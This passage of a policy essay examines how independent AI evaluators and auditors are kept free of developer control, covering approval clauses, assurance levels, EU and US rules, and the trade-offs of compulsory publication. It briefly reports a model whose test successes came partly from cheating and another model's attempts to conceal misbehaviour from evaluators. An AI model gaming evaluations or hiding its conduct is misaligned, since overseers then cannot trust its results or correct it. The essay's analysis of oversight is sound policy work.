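Bak-Coleman also notes that the rule against control covers only the developer under evaluation. Anthropic could, without breaching the rule, have financial control over an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held. Such an evaluator might publish bad news about OpenAI more readily than good news. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the shares, but readers of Goodfire's reports should know about the investment.

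When two American heart associations write guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them. An AI evaluator could similarly let an employee with a conflict of interest run tests but exclude them from decisions about what to publish.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. He is right, but a longer checklist wouldn't solve this problem, and guaranteeing evaluators access would do more to reduce it.

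His criticism of the Forum's members is harder to assess. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes twelve organisations with overlapping staff, board members and donors. For example, one METR board member had previously been METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. If METR and Transluce reached the same conclusion about a model, these ties would make the second opinion somewhat less informative than one from an organisation unconnected to either, though they don't show that anyone suppressed a finding.

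Outsiders also can't check whether an evaluator meets AEF-1 if they can't see its contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used the standard to analyse twelve evaluation projects, but their contract terms weren't public, so access and independence had to be inferred from other signs. The paper warns that "not documented" doesn't mean absent. A project with a secret approval clause could look as independent as one without it.

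A good contract would allow the evaluator to disclose its terms. Charnock and colleagues list four areas for such a contract to cover: access, the handling of confidential information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. They mention escrow, in which a third party keeps the material, as one possible rule for sensitive notes. If a developer later denied a finding, the evaluator could prove it from the notes without having kept its own copies. That protection would fail if the developer chose who held the notes and when to release them.

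### Audits and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions, rather than only test individual models. Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute led the work, and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch.

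The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
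| AAL-3 | More than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and his co-authors describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows why reliance on the company matters, because its forecast depended partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR couldn't verify. At AAL-4, auditors could tell if such assurances were false.

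The levels measure how much the auditors know, which can be very different from how much the public learns. An AAL-2 audit might find twelve weaknesses in a company's monitoring, while the public summary mentions only three. The audit would deserve more confidence than an AAL-1 test, but readers might learn more from an AAL-1 test published in full.

The paper's position on publication falls between the Forum's letter and OpenAI's approval clauses. It recommends what amounts to an accuracy review, in which auditors give the company structured opportunities to correct factual errors but prevent it from unduly influencing the conclusions. Auditors and companies could publish a summary or a redacted version and share the full report with the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

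Sending the full report to the board is a valuable protection because it prevents managers from hiding findings about their own department from the directors. But the executive summary doesn't specify who decides when the company considers a passage too sensitive to publish and the auditor disagrees. If the company decides, its redaction right is as broad as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic have used.

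To enforce standards, Brundage and his co-authors propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want standardised terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

Losing accreditation would punish the auditor, but the developer is usually the one that wants to block a report. The oversight body could therefore refuse to recognise any audit carried out under an approval clause. A developer could still insist on a veto, but it couldn't call the result an accredited audit. This restriction would matter to the developer if governments required accredited audits before buying AI systems. The paper recommends including audit requirements in government procurement, with the strictest ones in areas such as health and defence.

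Because companies change their systems constantly, the paper proposes that audit conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This is sensible, but it could give a developer another reason to delay an unfavourable report, since the conclusions might expire before anyone reads them.

A fixed publication date would prevent this. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post about benchmark scores, proposes that auditors test a version very close to the final model and commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. Under such a rule, AISI would have published its GPT-6 Astra findings on 3 September, when OpenAI released the model, instead of 25 days later. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* also recommends that no single funder be essential to an auditor and that companies hold no seats on the auditor's board.

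### What developers' standards cover

Developers have also written their own guidance. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its members' practices in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*. The report gives outside assessments three purposes: to confirm a developer's claims about its models, to make the methods more robust by adding independent ones, and to supplement the developer's expertise.

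An evaluator can serve all three purposes without publishing anything. If a biologist privately told OpenAI that its test for dangerous virology knowledge was too easy, OpenAI would gain both expertise and a better method. The developers also say they carry out assessments "where appropriate", which lets them decide that an assessment isn't appropriate. A developer could therefore treat an outside assessment as private advice, though the Forum's members may well intend to publish most results.

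OpenAI's more detailed guidance from May 2026, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, is mainly about whether a result is valid. It recommends that evaluators report the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked for problems such as cheating.

Much of what OpenAI recommends would help readers, including those who distrust the company. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. Excluding those reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators show readers which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision. An evaluator free to publish anything could still mislead the public by reporting only the 13-hour estimate.

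The guidance also discourages tests that make a model look safer than it is. In a hacking test by AISI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should describe the score in such cases as a lower bound. A developer that wanted only favourable headlines would have little reason to recommend this.

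But OpenAI doesn't address whether evaluators need its approval to publish, or whether they should tell readers about redactions and cancelled tests. It makes its list of recommended details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" without explaining who decides what counts as a concern. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 defined the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If the same definition applied here, the exception could cover most of the evidence from a pre-release test.

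The evaluators' letter is meant to stop developers from interfering with correct findings, while OpenAI's playbook is meant to stop evaluators from publishing incorrect ones, so neither can replace the other. OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. Anyone who adopts them could address developer interference by adding an item to the playbook's list on who could approve or redact the report and whether they removed anything that affected the conclusions.

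### The European Union's Code of Practice

Unlike a standard, a law binds developers whether or not they agree to it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that refuse must still comply with the Act.

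According to Tech Policy Press, the Code sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment, with exceptions such as when the developer has searched properly but can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office has also held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

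Developers that sign the Code must send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. In doing so, they should respect existing confidentiality obligations and leave evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. These two conditions can conflict if an evaluator has signed a contract with an approval clause, because the developer could argue that the clause is an existing confidentiality obligation. The Code may not override that contract, even though it recognises the evaluator's control over publication.

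The Code has a firmer rule for outside researchers who get free access to a model to help monitor it after release. The developer can't retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they meet conditions such as protecting users' data. The developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances apply, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk.

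This puts part of the safe harbour proposal into practice and adds a deadline. In its vulnerability policy, OpenAI only "aims" to authorise publication within 90 days. However, the European deadline applies to researchers who study released models. It doesn't clearly help an evaluator that tests a model before release, when a developer has the most to lose from bad news.

The AI Office supervises compliance with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches its obligations up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. An evaluator whose report is blocked can complain, but must then wait for the Commission to decide whether to impose a fine.

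### American laws on audits

American states have approached the subject in several ways, and some of their proposals concern auditors' conduct more than their reports:

| Law or bill | What it provides | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Creates a duty to be audited, which doesn't by itself let the auditor publish |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies, approved by the attorney general, would certify developers that volunteered | A certificate would show that a developer passed, without showing what the assessors found |
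| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | Regulates auditors without requiring any developer to hire one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The public relies on the developer's own documents |

Illinois deals most directly with developers that would prefer no audit, by requiring one. But the public benefit depends on who receives the report. If an auditor in 2028 found that a company's monitoring missed a fifth of what its AI agents do, and the report went only to the company, nobody outside would see this important finding.

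If the report goes to a regulator, the regulator can order the company to fix the problem, but customers still won't know about it, and the regulator may have to keep trade secrets confidential. If the company has to publish a summary, the public will learn something, but the company will choose the wording. It could write that the auditor "identified opportunities to extend monitoring coverage", which would be true but nearly useless. The auditor can correct a summary like that only if it has the right to speak publicly about its findings.

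As introduced, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A developer might then have used a certificate in court while the evidence behind it stayed private. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Anyone who relies on a certificate in court should at least have to disclose the report that supports it.

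AB 1405 would let people report an auditor to the state for misconduct, such as taking money to leave out a finding. But an auditor whose client blocked its report wouldn't have committed misconduct, and the bill's register wouldn't help get that report published.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a useful rule on redaction. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but they can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. When they do, they must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

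This is close to a compulsory redaction statement, but it applies to developers' documents and not to reports by outside evaluators. Extending it to those reports would be a modest change. An Anthropic redaction in a METR report would then come with a reason that a state official could check against the original text. Readers now have only the companies' and METR's descriptions.

When the largest developers release a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires them to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. A company that used none would have to say so. But a company that used two evaluators and ended a third evaluation early could perhaps describe only the first two. To cover cancelled evaluations, a disclosure rule would have to mention them explicitly.

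The only national commitment is the voluntary White House accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed in September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by hiring one evaluator and refusing to let it publish. Breaking the pledge might embarrass a company, but an evaluator couldn't go to court to get its report released.

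### Whether compulsory publication would backfire

The main objection to a legal right to publish is that developers would share less with evaluators. METR gave this as a reason for accepting OpenAI's approval rights. Without those rights, OpenAI might not have told METR about GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and the public would have learned less.

This objection is reasonable, but the public can learn more even when the developer shares less. Suppose there are 100 important facts about a model. Under an agreement with a veto, the developer shares 80 with the evaluator and lets it publish 40. If the evaluator could publish everything it learned, the developer might share only 50, but the public would learn all 50. The public would learn less only if the developer shared fewer than 40. Either way, the evaluator would have fewer facts on which to base its judgment and its advice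 to the developer.

The usual reply is that a law can also require access. If the developer in the example had to hand over 90 of the 100 facts, it couldn't respond to a publication right by sharing only 50. The evaluator would know more than it did under the voluntary agreement, and the public could learn much more, even after the developer had redacted real secrets. The objection is therefore strongest against a law that guarantees publication but lets the developer decide how much access to give.

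Compulsory access also has limits. A law can require a company to hand over an incident log, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a suspicion that nobody wrote down. Lawyers might advise staff to keep fewer records or to answer each request as narrowly as possible. An evaluator with legal powers could then get more documents but less help understanding them. Protecting employees who speak to evaluators and penalizing companies that destroy or withhold records would reduce this problem.

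A developer could also obey the law and still put pressure on its auditor. If the law let the developer choose its auditor each year, it could replace one that published a harsh report. The developer would lose most of that power if an independent body assigned the auditor, or if each auditor served for several years and the developer could not dismiss it over its findings.
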